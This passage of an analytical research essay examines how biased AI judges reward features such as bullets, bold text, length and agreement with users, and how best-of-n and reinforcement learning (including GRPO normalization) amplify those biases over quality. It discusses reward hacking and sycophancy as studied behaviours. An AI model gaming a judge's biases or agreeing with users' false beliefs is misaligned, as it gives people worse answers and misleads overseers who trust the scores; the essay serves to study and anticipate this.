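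An AI judge rewards both quality and the feature. If each unit of either takes a fixed amount of effort, a worker trying to maximize the score would put all their effort into whichever raises it more per unit of effort. With b at 0.1, the worker would add only bullets if a correct statement took more than ten times as much effort as a bullet.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a better scoring rule can get people to do the work instead of gaming the score. In their model, an evaluator sees only certain features of a person's work, and several kinds of effort can raise each one. For example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of cheating adds three points to the test score, an hour of copying adds three to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds two to both. If only the test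 counts, the student does best by cheating. If test and homework count equally, studying earns four points an hour and cheating or copying earns three, so the student studies.

But if an hour of studying added only one point to each score, the student could get the same scores from twenty minutes of cheating and twenty of copying. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result that if a person can replace some kind of effort with a mixture that takes less effort and leaves every feature at least as high, no rule that rewards higher features will induce the original kind. If no such mixture exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce it. Real improvement can therefore be worthwhile if it raises several features at once, even when other methods raise each one with less effort.

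*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) also finds that relative costs are decisive. In its model, moving the pass mark changes who games the test and who improves, but the overall pattern depends on the cost and effectiveness of each option. People close to the pass mark choose cheap, risky manipulation over expensive, reliable improvement.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers repeated tests. With a single test, nobody improves if improving takes more effort per unit than gaming. If people keep 90% of an improvement until the next round and value that round 90% as much as the current one, improving can be worthwhile even when it takes up to about five times as much effort as gaming. This may not help much with a trained policy, because a habit of adding bullets lasts as well as a new skill.

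The comparison with workers and students has limits. A policy has no fixed number of hours to allocate, and best-of-n involves no choice of effort. Changing a feature by the same amount also often takes a larger shift in probability as the policy moves further from its usual behavior, so the gain is usually split between quality and bias instead of going entirely to one. The comparison still holds in that optimization favors whatever adds the most score per nat or training update, rather than per hour.

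### When quality offers no resistance

A feature is even easier to vary if it is independent of quality. A policy can then add bullets without losing any points for quality, so the only limit is how improbable the extra bullets make the response under the original model. Reinforcement learning can keep adding bullets as long as each one increases the reward by more than it increases the KL penalty.

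Suppose instead that too many bullets break up an explanation, and that x bullets beyond the usual number lower its quality by 0.005x². The first few do little harm. The tenth extra bullet adds a bonus of 0.1 points and lowers quality by 0.095, but the eleventh lowers quality by 0.105, so the score peaks at ten extra bullets even with no KL penalty. The answer has then gained a full point of bonus and lost half a point of quality. The loss of quality limits the bias, but the reader gets a worse answer. When the number of bullets doesn't affect quality, it can grow much further, and the only harm to quality is that selection improves it less than it otherwise would.

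Formatting can be varied almost independently of content. *From Lists to Emojis* measured how judges respond to formatting alone by taking answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text or emojis, and removing it. This produced 200 pairs for each pattern that were otherwise identical. GPT-4 Turbo favored the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, counting ties as half.

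Length is harder to increase, since a policy that runs out of useful things to write must repeat itself or pad, and a judge may mark down obvious filler, as GPT-4o-mini did. Agreeing with the user makes an answer less accurate only when the user is wrong. The judge can penalize that mistake only if it recognizes it, so when it doesn't know the correct answer, agreeing with the user is as easy as adding a bullet point.

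## At how many candidates does the bias overtake quality?

If quality and the bonus both follow normal distributions, the bias share is the same however many candidates the developer draws. A bias that initially contributes less than quality can therefore catch up only if the gain in quality slows while the gain from the bonus keeps growing. This can happen if quality has a ceiling, or if the feature has a longer upper tail than quality, which makes extreme bonuses more common than extreme quality.

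The next table gives the expected highest value among n draws, in standard deviations above the mean, and shows how much it depends on the shape of the distribution.

| Distribution | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, half of answers right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | stops |
| Normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | like √(2 ln n) |
| Exponential | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 8.8 | like ln n |
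| Power law (chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³) | 1.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 32 | like n^(1/3) |

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply a classical theorem that, for most distributions, the rescaled maximum of a large sample approaches one of three limiting shapes. These correspond roughly to bounded quantities, light tails and heavy tails. The exponential and normal distributions both belong to the light-tailed class, but the exponential's maximum grows much faster as the sample grows. So a feature can overtake quality without having a heavy tail, as long as its tail is longer than quality's.

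### When quality has a ceiling

Suppose an answer is either right (Q = 1) or wrong (Q = 0), and the policy is right with probability p. Let F be standard normal and independent of Q, and let b be 0.2. A wrong answer then beats a right one only if its F exceeds the right answer's F by more than 5, which happens in about one in 5,000 such pairs.

Gui and colleagues give an exact formula for this case. In the notation used here, the log odds that an answer with score s is right are

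ln(p/(1 − p)) + (2s − 1)/(2b²)

With p = 0.5, an answer that scores 0.7 has odds of about 148 to 1 of being right. This judge is very good at recognizing correct answers, and once the pool contains one, a correct answer almost always wins. The quality gain therefore soon reaches its limit of 1 − p. Further candidates can only supply a right answer with a higher F, so the bias gain is about 0.2 times the expected maximum of F among the right answers. With n candidates there are about pn of these, which puts the crossover where

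0.2 · m_pn = 1 − p

At p = 0.5, quality can contribute at most 0.5 points. The bonus matches that when the winner's F is 2.5 standard deviations above average, which takes about 98 right answers, or roughly 200 candidates. The bias share is 20% at n = 4, 36% at n = 16 and 55% at n = 1,000. It rises very slowly after the crossover, and reaching 75% would take tens of trillions of candidates.

| Chance of a right answer (p) | Most that quality can gain | F needed to match it | Right answers needed | Crossover n |
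|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 98 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The same bias overtakes quality with fewer candidates as the model improves, because there is less quality left to gain. If a developer trains a policy from 50% to 90% accuracy and keeps the same judge, the crossover falls from about 200 candidates to 2, even though the bonus and its spread haven't changed.

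The variance rule doesn't account for how much selection can improve correctness. Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.3 whether the policy is right 10% of the time (p = 0.1) or 90% of the time (p = 0.9), so the rule predicts a bias share of 31% in both cases. But a correct answer scores 0.9 above the policy's average at p = 0.1 and only 0.1 above it at p = 0.9.

Very hard problems are an exception, because small pools often contain no right answer. At p = 0.1, both answers are wrong in about four pairs out of five. The bonus is slightly ahead of quality at n = 2 (0.093 points against 0.090), but quality leads from n = 3 until the crossover in the table. At p = 0.01, the bonus leads until about 37 candidates.

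The bias hardly reduces accuracy in any row of the table, because an unbiased judge would also find a right answer whenever the pool had one. The winning answers just have more of the feature than they need.

The crossover is very sensitive to b. At p = 0.5, it falls at 200 candidates when b = 0.2, about a dozen when b = 0.4, and about 4 million when b = 0.1. Even a 10% error in b roughly doubles or halves it, to about 440 candidates at b = 0.18 or about 107 at b = 0.22. Because bias is hard to separate from quality, predictions of a real crossover are unlikely to be accurate to better than an order of magnitude.

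A ratio of 0.2 is consistent with the results of Yano and colleagues, who scored up to 10,000 answers per mathematics problem with six reward models. They report the mean and variance of the scores separately for right and wrong answers. On grade-school problems, the standard deviation among right answers was 0.4 to 0.9 times the average gap between right and wrong ones. On a harder set, it was 0.7 to 1.3 times the gap. A bonus with a ratio of 0.2 would account for a modest part of this variation. If a single bias caused all the variation among right answers, even the lowest ratio, 0.4, would put the crossover at about a dozen candidates for p = 0.5. But the variation also includes noise, real differences in how well the right answers are explained, and probably differences between problems, so these ratios are upper limits on the bias.

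### When the feature has the longer tail

Now suppose that quality has no ceiling. Let Q be standard normal and let the bonus bF be exponential with mean 0.5. Its standard deviation is also 0.5, so the bonus accounts for 20% of the variance in scores. A normal bonus with the same variance would supply 20% of the selected advantage at every n.

The calculation starts with the chance that an answer scores above some high value s. If its quality is q, the bonus has to exceed s − q, which has probability exp(−2(s − q)). Averaging over all values of q brings in the mean of exp(2Q), which is e² for a standard normal Q. This gives

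P(S > s) ≈ exp(2 − 2s)

The approximation ignores answers whose quality alone exceeds s, which are rare when s is high. The highest of n scores should lie near s = 1 + 0.5 ln n, where this probability equals 1/n. The expected highest score is about 0.29 above that, because the distribution of the maximum is skewed upward. The average answer scores 0.5, so the selected answer's expected advantage over the average is about 0.5 ln n + 0.79.

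To find the part that comes from quality, consider all answers with the same high score. An answer of quality q needs a bonus of s − q to be among them, so each extra point of quality makes membership e² times more likely. Weighting a standard normal by exp(2q) gives another normal distribution with a mean of 2. Quality among the winners therefore levels off at 2, and the bonus supplies the rest:

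bias gain ≈ 0.5 ln n − 1.21

The two gains are equal when ln n is about 6.4, so the crossover is near 600 candidates. Quality hasn't quite reached 2 by then, and correcting for that lowers the crossover to about 540.

| n | Quality gain | Bias gain | Bias share | Quality gain with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.46 | 0.60 | 29% | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 40% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 2.26 | 53% | 3.24 |
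| 10,000 | 2.00 | 3.39 | 63% | 3.85 |

Unlike in the right-or-wrong example, the bias here greatly reduces the gain in quality. With 10,000 candidates, the gain would be almost twice as large with an unbiased judge.

Quality stops rising at around 2 because, beyond that, a higher score is more likely to come from extra bonus than from extra quality. Each extra point of bonus makes an answer about 7.4 times rarer, however large the bonus already is. An extra point of quality makes an answer 1.6 times rarer between 0 and 1, 4.5 times between 1 and 2, and 12 times between 2 and 3. In an Alignment Forum post on Goodhart's law, Drake uses the same reasoning to explain why two normal quantities share an extreme score between them while heavier-tailed ones don't. Drake warns that normal toy models can be very misleading, because most real quantities have longer tails.

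In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Li (2026) proves a closely related result for random noise whose upper tail decays exponentially. When quality is normally distributed and the noise scale is 0.5, the quality gain should level off at 2. In Li's simulation, it was 1.96 at n = 16,384.

Length is the most obvious feature that might have a long tail. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. On average, a prompt's 90th-percentile length was 4.6 times its median, and its 99th-percentile length was 10.8 times its median. An exponential distribution starting at zero would give 3.3 and 6.6, so these tails were longer than in the example. Wang and colleagues also conclude that length has a heavy tail among answers to the same prompt. But Perez-Ramirez and colleagues measured spreads that, relative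 to the mean, were less than half as wide as an exponential's, so the spread of lengths probably varies a lot between models and kinds of prompt.

A long tail in length doesn't guarantee a long tail in the bonus, because a judge may stop rewarding length at some point or penalize padding. The scores that Yano and colleagues collected are some evidence of this, at least in mathematics. If a long-tailed bonus were driving the highest scores, the score distribution should have a long upper tail. But among right answers to the grade-school problems, five of the six reward models had a shorter upper tail than lower tail. The exponential example may therefore be too pessimistic for those reward models, though this is weak evidence about open-ended writing, where padding is harder to recognize.

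A small sample can miss rare answers that the judge greatly overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets stuck in a list and produces 100 extra bullets, for which the judge gives ten points. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and there is no other bias, these answers supply 8% of the gain at n = 16 and about 82% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n is around 1/δ, so a test on pools of 16 answers can't rule out a large effect at 1,000.

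If the bonus is capped, the bias share can instead fall as n grows. Suppose a judge gives two points for a bold heading, half of the answers have one, and quality again has a standard deviation of 1. The bias share is 52% at n = 2 but only about 30% at n = 100. By then nearly every winner has a heading, so a larger n adds almost nothing to the average bonus, but it still raises the winner's average quality.

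### When candidates tie on quality

If all the candidates are equally good, F alone decides the winner. The winner then has m_n·σ_F more of the feature than an average answer. This amount doesn't depend on b, because any positive b, however small, puts the candidates in the same order.

Suppose the judge gives a thousandth of a point per bullet, and the number of bullets has a standard deviation of 5. Among 16 otherwise tied answers, the winner has 8.8 more bullets than average, which raises its score by less than a hundredth of a point. A reader would notice the change in style, but it would barely show in the score. If quality instead had a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner would have only 0.04 more bullets than average.

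Random noise in the judge weakens this effect because it also breaks ties. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the winner has only about 0.4 extra bullets. The effect depends on how large the bonus is relative to everything else that can separate the tied answers, so a tiny bias has its full effect only when the judge is very consistent.

Coarse grades can also keep a tiny bonus from affecting selection. In a side experiment for *ReactionBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting reactions to videos, models scored each option separately from 1 to 10, and the top score was a tie on 52% to 81% of items, depending on the model. A bonus of a thousandth of a point will rarely change a whole-number grade, so it usually won't affect the choice if a developer picks at random among the top answers. Breaking ties with a finer score from the same judge may bring the bias back.

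Ties in quality are common in some settings. If only correctness counts, any two correct answers tie, which is why the crossover comes so early at p = 0.9. In a more extreme case from Li's experiments on program search, two language models each made 600 small edits to the same starting program, and 599 of the results from one model and all 600 from the other had identical quality. Best-of-n on either set would have selected almost entirely for whatever else the judge rewarded.

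*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models score such ties. It includes 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the range among the correct ones. The leading judges scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. The test limits how large a judge's preference among correct answers can be relative to correctness, which matters when answers differ in quality. But a judge with full marks could still slightly prefer "red" to the other colors every time, and best-of-n would then return "red" whenever it was among the candidates.

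Other tests measure only the direction of the preference. *Judging the Judges* uses pairs that should tie and counts any consistent preference as bias. This method is sensitive, but a 97% preference for markdown could come from a large bonus or from a tiny one in a judge with little noise. The two bonuses would produce the same results on tied pairs but affect verdicts very differently when one answer was better.

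### Locating the crossover in practice

Anyone using best-of-n therefore needs to know how much better than average the policy's best answers can be, how widely quality and the bonus vary within a prompt, how long the feature's tail is, and how many candidates the system will draw. For questions with a checkable answer, the room for improvement is 1 − p, and a few dozen answers per question are enough to estimate p roughly. The room for improvement is harder to measure for open-ended writing, because there is no natural maximum and graders may disagree about the best answers. Assuming a normal distribution isn't a safe substitute for measurement. When Aouad and colleagues plotted reference scores for 8,192 answers to each of several prompts, the scores departed from a normal distribution, especially in the tails.

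Measuring the spread of the bonus requires an estimate of b, and the best source is pairs of answers with the same content but different formatting. Checking the tail requires pools at least as large as the ones the system will use, and examining the winning answers. If a few very long or heavily formatted answers keep winning, the problem is worse than the standard deviations indicate.

It also helps to calculate the bias share separately for easy and hard prompts. In the right-or-wrong example with b = 0.2 and n = 16, if the policy is right 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, the bias share is 77% on the easy prompts and 16% on the hard ones. Averaging the gains over both groups before dividing gives 37%. This suggests that the bias hasn't yet overtaken quality, but on the easy prompts it did so at n = 2.

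## How does reinforcement learning divide its gain?

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty β controls how strongly high scores are favored, as the number of candidates does in best-of-n. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference policy to reach high scores, so 1/β measures the strength of that push.

### Two reweightings at once

Recall that the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(S/β), apart from rescaling. Since S = Q + bF, the multiplier is a product:

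exp(S/β) = exp(Q/β) · exp(bF/β)

If Q and F are independent among the reference policy's answers, the first factor changes only the distribution of quality and the second changes only the distribution of the feature. Q and F then remain independent after training, so the KL divergence is the sum of a part from the shift in quality and a part from the shift in the feature.

When both are normally distributed, the gains and the divergence are

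quality gain: ΔQ = σ_Q² / β

bias gain: bΔF = b²σ_F² / β

KL divergence = (σ_Q² + b²σ_F²) / (2β²)

The bias share therefore follows the same variance rule as in best-of-n, and it doesn't depend on β.

The quality gain doesn't depend on b. At a fixed β, a policy trained with a biased judge reaches the same average quality as one trained with an unbiased judge, but it also uses more bullets. In best-of-n, by contrast, a bonus always lowers quality somewhat, because only one answer can be selected.

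But the added bullets also increase the KL divergence, and developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note. In the tides example (σ_Q = 0.5, bσ_F = 1.0), setting β to 0.5 adds half a correct statement and 20 bullets. The divergence is 2.5 nats, 2.0 of which come from the bullets. With an unbiased judge, the same divergence would add 1.12 correct statements. At a fixed KL divergence, the biased judge therefore yields 45% of the possible quality gain, the same share as in best-of-n.

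Reinforcement learning raises the score slightly more per nat of divergence than best-of-n does. Best-of-16 moves the policy by 1.84 nats and raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, while ideal training with the same divergence raises it by 1.92. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two methods by limiting reinforcement learning to a divergence of Δ nats and setting n to e^Δ. The divergence of best-of-n is below ln n, which equals Δ, so best-of-n also meets the limit and the ideal trained policy must score at least as high.

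### When quality runs out of variance

To see what happens outside the normal case, consider a small increase in 1/β. Each gain then grows at a rate equal to that term's current variance, meaning its variance among the answers the policy writes at that point in training:

growth of the quality gain = Var(Q)

growth of the bias gain = b² · Var(F)

The bias share stays constant because normal distributions keep their variance when reweighted this way. But the variance of correctness falls almost to zero once nearly every answer is right, so nearly all of any further gain must come from the bonus.

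In the right-or-wrong example with b = 0.2, the bias gain is always 0.04/β, while the quality gain can't exceed 1 − p. Starting from p = 0.5, the quality gain initially grows about six times as fast as the bias gain (0.25 against 0.04). The two rates are equal at 1/β = 3.1, when the policy is right 96% of the time. By then bias has supplied only 21% of the total gain, but it supplies more than half of any further gain. The two total gains are equal at 1/β = 12.5.

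| Chance of a right answer (p) | 1/β at the crossover | KL at the crossover (nats) | KL of best-of-n at its crossover (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A policy that is already right 90% of the time reaches the crossover after moving less than 0.2 nats, and most training runs would pass that point without anyone noticing.

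The last column uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Wahi points out that this is only an upper limit on the divergence for a real language model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives numerical examples in which the true divergence levels off. This happens when a policy has few distinct answers. For example, if the best-scoring answer already appears a tenth of the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however many candidates are sampled.

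Best-of-n and training reach the crossover at similar distances from the reference policy, but training can go much further beyond it. In the p = 0.5 example, a bias share of 75% would take tens of trillions of candidates in best-of-n. Training reaches that share when β is a third of its crossover value, about 29 nats from the reference policy. The crossover in β is also less sensitive to the size of the bonus. Halving b to 0.1 raises the crossover from 1/β = 12.5 to 50 in training, and from 200 candidates to about 4 million in best-of-n.

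### The runaway condition

In the right-or-wrong example the bonus grows steadily, because a normally distributed feature becomes rarer faster and faster as it increases. Some features don't. Suppose each extra unit of F always makes an answer rarer by the same factor, so that it costs r nats however many units the answer already has. F then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/r. Reweighting by exp(bF/β) gives another exponential distribution, with mean

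1 / (r − b/β)

Each additional unit lowers an answer's log-probability by r nats, while the judge's bias raises it by b/β nats. The average stays finite as long as r is larger than b/β. As β falls toward b/r, b/β rises toward r and the average grows without limit.

If r = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the threshold is β = 0.1. If quality is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance rule gives a bias share of 10%.

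| β | Average of the feature | Bias gain | Quality gain | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 0.12 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.11 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 55% |
| 0.101 | 202 | 10.0 | 0.89 | 92% |

Cutting β from 1 to 0.2 adds about two units of the feature, while cutting it from 0.12 to 0.101 adds 190. A developer who lowers β in steps and sees only a small change in formatting each time could therefore see a much larger change at the next step.

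The same arithmetic applies to the policy that adds another bullet with probability 0.8 after each one. If each bullet adds 0.1 points to the score, the threshold is a β of about 0.45. Below that, the ideal policy never stops adding bullets.

Answers have finite length. If the policy can write at most 100 units, then at β = 0.1 every number of units from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the average is 50. At β = 0.05 the average is 98. In practice, a runaway means the policy fills the available space, unless the judge stops rewarding extra units first.

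A cap on the KL divergence prevents the runaway for an exponential feature, even though a fixed β doesn't. Reaching an average of 12 requires 3.2 nats, so a policy capped at 3.2 nats can't exceed that average. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL cap limits the average of any light-tailed quantity, but not that of a heavy-tailed one. Suppose the chance that F exceeds x falls as 1/x³. A policy could then write answers with F above 10,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behave normally. That would raise the average by about 15 units but require only 0.02 nats, because the KL divergence weights the change by how often the new policy makes it. With a heavy tail, every β is below the threshold.

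Their measurements suggest that this danger is remote for at least some reward models. They scored 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for sequences of words that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found in 1% of its answers would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. But these results are for total scores on short texts, and raising a single feature could still require a roughly constant amount of divergence per unit over the range that matters.

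### Predicting which behaviors grow

The growth rule holds even when Q and F aren't independent, if covariances replace the variances. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that as 1/β rises, the average of any behavior changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score under the current policy. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) They also give an exact formula for the total change:

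change in the behavior = Cov(behavior, exp(S/β)) / E[exp(S/β)]

with both quantities calculated on the reference policy's answers. For best-of-n, the change is n times the covariance between the behavior and U^(n−1), where U is the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Best-of-n therefore uses only the order of the scores, while training also uses their sizes.

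Shapira and his coauthors apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the reference policy agrees with probability p, the formula becomes

change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / E[exp(S/β)]

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(S/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no behavior. It is 0.25 when the policy agrees half of the time and about 0.01 when it agrees once in a hundred answers, so light training increases agreement about 25 times less in the second case. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is practically immune. That seems too optimistic for heavier training. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, a policy that starts at 1% will agree half of the time once β falls to about 0.22.

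The direction of the change can also reverse. In one of their constructions, every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score very high. Suppose 1% of the corrections score 3. Agreement then has the higher average score, so light training increases it. But as β falls, exp(S/β) gives more weight to the corrections that score 3, and once β is below about 0.44, the trained policy agrees less often than the reference policy. Comparing average scores therefore predicts the effect of light training more reliably than the effect of heavy training.

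The experiment used prompts that paired a question with a user's wrong answer or unfounded challenge. A model answered each prompt 64 times with instructions to support the user and 64 times with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then sorted the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-n on a different model's answers. As predicted, agreement rose with n on the prompts where the reward favored it and fell on the others. The evidence for training itself is weaker because it comes from a single model, which agreed with users more often after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiment also confirms only the direction of the change, not its size. The paper acknowledges that some of the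 measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone, since the two sets of answers came from different instructions.

### Group normalization hides the size of the bonus

When all the answers to a prompt are equally good, best-of-n picks the one with the most bullets, however small the bonus b is. In the ideal trained policy, the effect depends on the size of b, so a tiny bonus changes little. With b = 0.001, a standard deviation of 5 bullets and β = 0.1, the policy adds a quarter of a bullet on average, while best-of-16 adds 8.8.

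Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, loses this protection. It draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

If four answers of equal quality have F = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and b is 1, their scores are one point apart and the standard deviation is 1.118. The normalized scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If b is 0.001, the scores are a thousandth of a point apart and the standard deviation is 0.001118, so the normalized scores are the same. Because normalization cancels the bias coefficient, the policy learns to add bullets just as fast when b is 0.001 as when it is 1.

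The KL penalty no longer helps much either, because training now weighs it against a normalized score. In the example with a spread of 5 bullets and β = 0.1, ordinary training settles at a quarter of an extra bullet. If the feature is normally distributed, training on normalized scores settles at 50 extra bullets, whatever the value of b.

Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This protects against a bonus only if it is about as small as the constant. With a constant of 0.0001, the four answers above keep 92% of their normalized scores at b = 0.001, 53% at b = 0.0001 and 10% at b = 0.00001.

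With only two answers in a group, normalization discards even more information. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalization then keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. The higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether they differ by a serious factual error or by one bullet point.

Normalization divides quality and bonus by the same number, so their shares within a group stay the same. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when uncorrelated rewards are added, each reward's correlation with the normalized total is its standard deviation divided by that of the total before normalization. For the bonus, this correlation is bσ_F/σ_S, and its square is the bias share from the variance rule.

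The division changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose F has a standard deviation of 1, b is 0.01, and correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 in groups with both right and wrong answers. With the division, a group in which every answer is right pushes the policy toward the feature 50 times harder than a mixed group does, whereas without it the two push equally hard. If 5% of the groups are tied on quality, the division lets them supply 72% of the total push toward the feature.

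Tied groups also become more common as the policy becomes more accurate. In groups of eight, a policy that is right half of the time on every prompt produces a tie in less than 1% of groups. This rises to 43% at 90% accuracy and 92% at 99%. If a program checked only correctness, the policy would learn nothing from these groups, because every answer would have the same score. A judge with a small preference for bullets would score the bulleted answers higher, so the policy would learn to use bullets.

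The same thing happens on very hard prompts, where every answer is wrong. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected course of training for a simple policy with three behaviors. One earns nothing, one always earns a small side reward, and one earns the main reward with some probability. Under plain policy gradient, which doesn't normalize, the policy ends up pursuing the main reward whenever the side reward is worth less than the main reward times the probability of earning it. If that probability is 0.3, for example, the policy ends up pursuing the main reward as long as the side reward is worth less than 0.3 of it.

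Under GRPO with groups of eight, at that same probability, side rewards up to 0.21 were safe if the policy already favored the main task. If it started out favoring the side reward, even a side reward a thousandth the size of the main one took over completely. Groups without a single success contain only two scores, zero and the side reward, and normalization rescales any gap between two scores to the same size. But when the main task succeeded at least 75% of the time, GRPO was more lenient than plain policy gradient, and any side reward smaller than the main one was safe. Normalization is therefore most harmful on prompts where the policy rarely succeeds, at least when the two rewards compete, as they do in this calculation.

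### Noise, extreme rewards and other algorithms

The four-answer example assumes that only bullets separate the scores, which is rarely true of real reward models. If the scores of equally good answers also vary by 0.1 points for unrelated reasons, a bonus of 0.001 per bullet accounts for about 1% of the typical difference. Normalization then mostly amplifies the unrelated variation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument about noise. It reports that when a reward model scored open-ended answers, leaving out the division raised a chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on a standard test from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. These results fit the idea that normalization magnifies meaningless differences, but they don't show how much of the harm came from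 bias and how much from noise.

Other evidence seems to favor normalization. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images with a deliberately absurd reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A stronger model judged 48–53% of the outputs to be reward hacking after training with GRPO, and 67–68% after training with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They attribute GRPO's advantage to normalization, which they think dilutes extreme rewards, but they didn't test this by removing the division from GRPO alone.

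Their explanation is compatible with b vanishing. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains the refusal phrase and scores 6 points higher than the other seven. RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it 2.65. If the gap were 0.006 points, RLOO would give it 0.006, but GRPO would still give it 2.65. Normalization therefore shrinks a huge bias and enlarges a tiny one, and people usually worry about biases that look tiny in AI judges.

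*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how several variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a bonus of a thousandth of a point again has a thousandth of the effect of a one-point bonus. DAPO still divides, but it discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This removes the most dangerous groups if the filter uses correctness. If it uses the judge's total score, a tiny bonus is enough to make the scores differ and keep the group in.

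Leaving out the division can also stop a model from earning rewards that the developer wants it to earn. In *GDPO*'s (2026) tool-calling experiments, a model trained with ordinary GRPO used the correct format 76% of the time, while one trained without the division never did, though their accuracy was almost the same. The paper suggests that removing the division made training unstable.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

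The exponential formula describes the best policy for a given β, but real training may stop well short of that policy or may not be designed to reach it. Some developers use no KL penalty, and the length of training then plays the role of 1/β. If each step multiplied every answer's probability by exp(0.01·S) and rescaled, a thousand steps would give exactly the ideal policy for β = 0.1, and two thousand would give the one for β = 0.05. Without a penalty, training has no natural stopping point, so a bias that was negligible after a thousand steps can come to dominate later.

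Training also draws new answers from the updated policy at each step, so a habit that has become more common appears in more samples and gets more reinforcement. The ideal calculation already includes this effect, because its growth rate is the variance under the current policy, but normalization speeds it up. In the right-or-wrong example, the standard deviation of the score falls from about 0.54 to 0.2 as wrong answers disappear, so each step pushes 2.7 times as hard on the bonus as at the start. If the bonus had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead, the factor would be about 500.

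Simple models of this process can be accurate. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* considers a reward that encourages varied answers, where training settles at a balance between two answers, and calculates how normalization shifts that balance. The shift is as large as 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter policies ended within 0.01 of the prediction. But that task has only a few possible answers, and open-ended writing has far more.

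Second, the ideal policy adjusts to each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on tied prompts can therefore give the model a formatting habit that spreads to prompts where quality still varies, or even to prompts where the judge gives no bonus for it. The formula for one prompt does not account for this spread.

Limited exploration, by contrast, makes some biases less dangerous than the formula implies. The ideal policy reweights every possible answer, including those with a probability of one in a trillion, but training can reinforce only answers that the policy generates. Wahi similarly distinguishes between the behaviors a model could represent and those an optimizer finds within its budget. The heavy-tailed example above depends on answers with F above 10,000, which the reference policy generates once in a trillion attempts. A training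 run with a few million samples would almost certainly not include one.

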